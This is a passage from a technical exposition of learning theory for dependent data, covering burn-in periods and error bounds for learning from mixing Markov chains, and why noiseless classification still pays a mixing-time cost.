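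Linear rules with normally distributed inputs satisfy the middle condition with α = 2 and C = 3. On a finite chain, every class satisfies it with α = 2 and C equal to one over the probability of the rarest state.

The excess error is then at most the sum of three terms. One is the usual error from noise, which has the same bound as with independent examples. Another is r², where r is a scale that the analyst chooses. The last is

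B² N_r exp(−T r^(4 − 2α) / (8C‖Γ‖²)),

where B is the largest possible value of the differences f and N_r is the number of functions needed to approximate all differences of size r. This term covers the chance that a bad rule looks good because the path has missed the inputs where it is wrong. When α = 2, the power of r in the exponent is zero. A path that is long enough to expose large errors then exposes small ones almost as reliably, because N_r grows only slowly for simple classes. After the burn-in, the dependence no longer affects the leading term.

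Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, dropped the requirement that f* be the true relationship. It is enough that the class is convex, meaning that it contains every average of two of its members, or that the noise has mean zero at each input. The data must be stationary with a β-mixing coefficient that falls fast enough, and the differences f must satisfy

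‖f‖_Ψp ≤ L ‖f‖₂^η, for some L and some η between 0 (excluded) and 1.

Here ‖f‖₂ is the root mean square of f, and ‖f‖_Ψp is a stricter measure that gives more weight to rare large values. For p = ∞ it is the maximum of |f|. The condition therefore requires a difference with a small root mean square to have small extreme values too.

Smooth functions satisfy this condition. One example is the class of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with slopes between −1/2 and 1/2, under uniform inputs. The difference f of two such functions has a slope between −1 and 1. If |f| reaches a height h ≤ 1 somewhere, it falls towards zero at a rate of at most 1, so its mean square is at least h³/3. The maximum of |f| is then at most 1.45 ‖f‖₂^(2/3), which gives η = 2/3. The condition also holds for finite classes and for linear rules with well-behaved inputs.

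The leading term again contains a variance like σ², so fixed noise still increases the error as much as before. For linear regression with fresh bounded noise, the error is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n times the noise variance. The theorem requires a far longer burn-in than appears necessary from the exact formula. Suppose the ten coordinates and the noise are all ±1, τ = 50 and δ = 0.05. The theorem then requires blocks of about 800 steps and a path of about 475 million steps, if its unspecified constant is 1. In the exact calculation with normal inputs, the excess error is within 10% of its final form after about 6,000 steps.

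### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

*Learning ergodic dynamical systems from a finite trajectory* (Kachaiev, Villa and Rosasco, 2026) studies prediction of the next state by nonlinear least squares. The path need not start from the stationary distribution, and the guarantees also cover systems with longer memory and finite state spaces. The paper measures error under the stationary distribution and assumes that the chain approaches this distribution exponentially fast, at the same rate from every starting state. The bounds use this rate to account for both the dependence between steps and the time it takes for the influence of the starting state to fade.

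*Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory* (Wang and Tyagi, 2026) studies a system that picks one of K rules at random at every step. Under stability assumptions, the error for rule i depends on Tp_i, where T is the number of steps and p_i is the probability of picking that rule. If a rule is picked 1% of the time over 50,000 steps, its effective sample size is 500 because the rule is rarely used, not because the system mixes slowly.

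Shen, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *SGD with Dependent Data*, obtained the rate for independent examples using plain SGD with a suitable schedule of step sizes. They do not assume mixing, but given the past, the noise must again have mean zero, and each new input must have mean zero and vary in every direction. The resampling chain with τ = 50 fails the mean-zero condition on inputs, because its expected next input is 0.98 times the present one.

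The mixing-time factor returns when the noise is the state of the chain. *High-Probability PL-SGD with Markovian Noise* (2026) uses a chain that switches between −1 and +1 with probability ε at each step. SGD minimizes x²/2, but each gradient contains the current state as an error. The paper proves that the squared error cannot shrink faster than order t_mix/k after k steps on all such chains. With ε = 0.01, this is the resampling chain with τ = 50 and two equally likely states, so the errors have the same long-run variance factor of 99.

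*Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) goes beyond the squared loss for learners with many separate paths. For a single path, *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (2026) addresses the problem that a learner rarely knows how fast its chain mixes. A regenerative process restarts at random times, which divide the path into independent blocks. The paper's error bound depends on the observed blocks, except for one unknown term that accounts for unusually long blocks.

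### Why noiseless classification still pays

The lower bound of order τd/ε steps for classification on the resampling chain holds even though the labels contain no noise. Repeated inputs are useful in regression because the labels are noisy. Without noise, the learner gets all the information at an input from one label, and the remaining 49 steps of the stay add nothing. The sample then serves only to cover the space.

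Covering also takes longer in classification. In linear regression, d inputs in general position determine the rule everywhere, so the burn-in depends on d and τ but not on the accuracy. In the hard classification problem, the label of one rare point gives no information about the labels of the others, and the points can be rarer when the target error ε is smaller. A distribution chosen for each ε can therefore keep the learner in its burn-in however small ε gets.

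The moment condition of Ziemann and Tu reflects the same difference. Subtracting one yes-or-no rule from another gives 1 or −1 where they disagree and 0 elsewhere, so the fourth power of the result equals its square. The condition therefore holds with α = 1 and C = 1, but no larger α works with a constant C that covers arbitrarily small regions of disagreement. With α = 1, the exponent in the last term of their bound contains r², and the learner can only rule out errors above order ‖Γ‖² ln(N_r)/T, so the dependence stays in the leading term.

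The burn-in ends for any fixed finite class and fixed distribution. Suppose a class has 550 rules and any two of them disagree with probability at least 0.001. On the resampling chain with τ = 50, about 465,000 steps are enough to ensure, with probability 0.95, that every wrong rule makes at least one mistake on the path, and the error is then zero. But no single sample size works for every distribution, because the probability that two rules disagree can be arbitrarily small.

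Independent label noise brings classification closer to regression. Suppose a learner must identify the correct label of one point with 99% confidence. Without noise, a single visit is enough. The number of independent examples of the point is roughly Poisson, and e^(−4.6) is 0.01, so an independent sample must contain 4.6 examples of the point on average. On the resampling chain with τ = 50, the learner needs an average of 4.6 separate stays, or 230 steps at the point. Now suppose each step shows the wrong label with probability 0.4, independently of the others, and the learner takes a majority vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 233 independent examples of the point are enough on average, while the chain needs about 460 steps there. Dependence therefore multiplies the number of examples needed at this point by 50 without noise, but only by about 2 with it.
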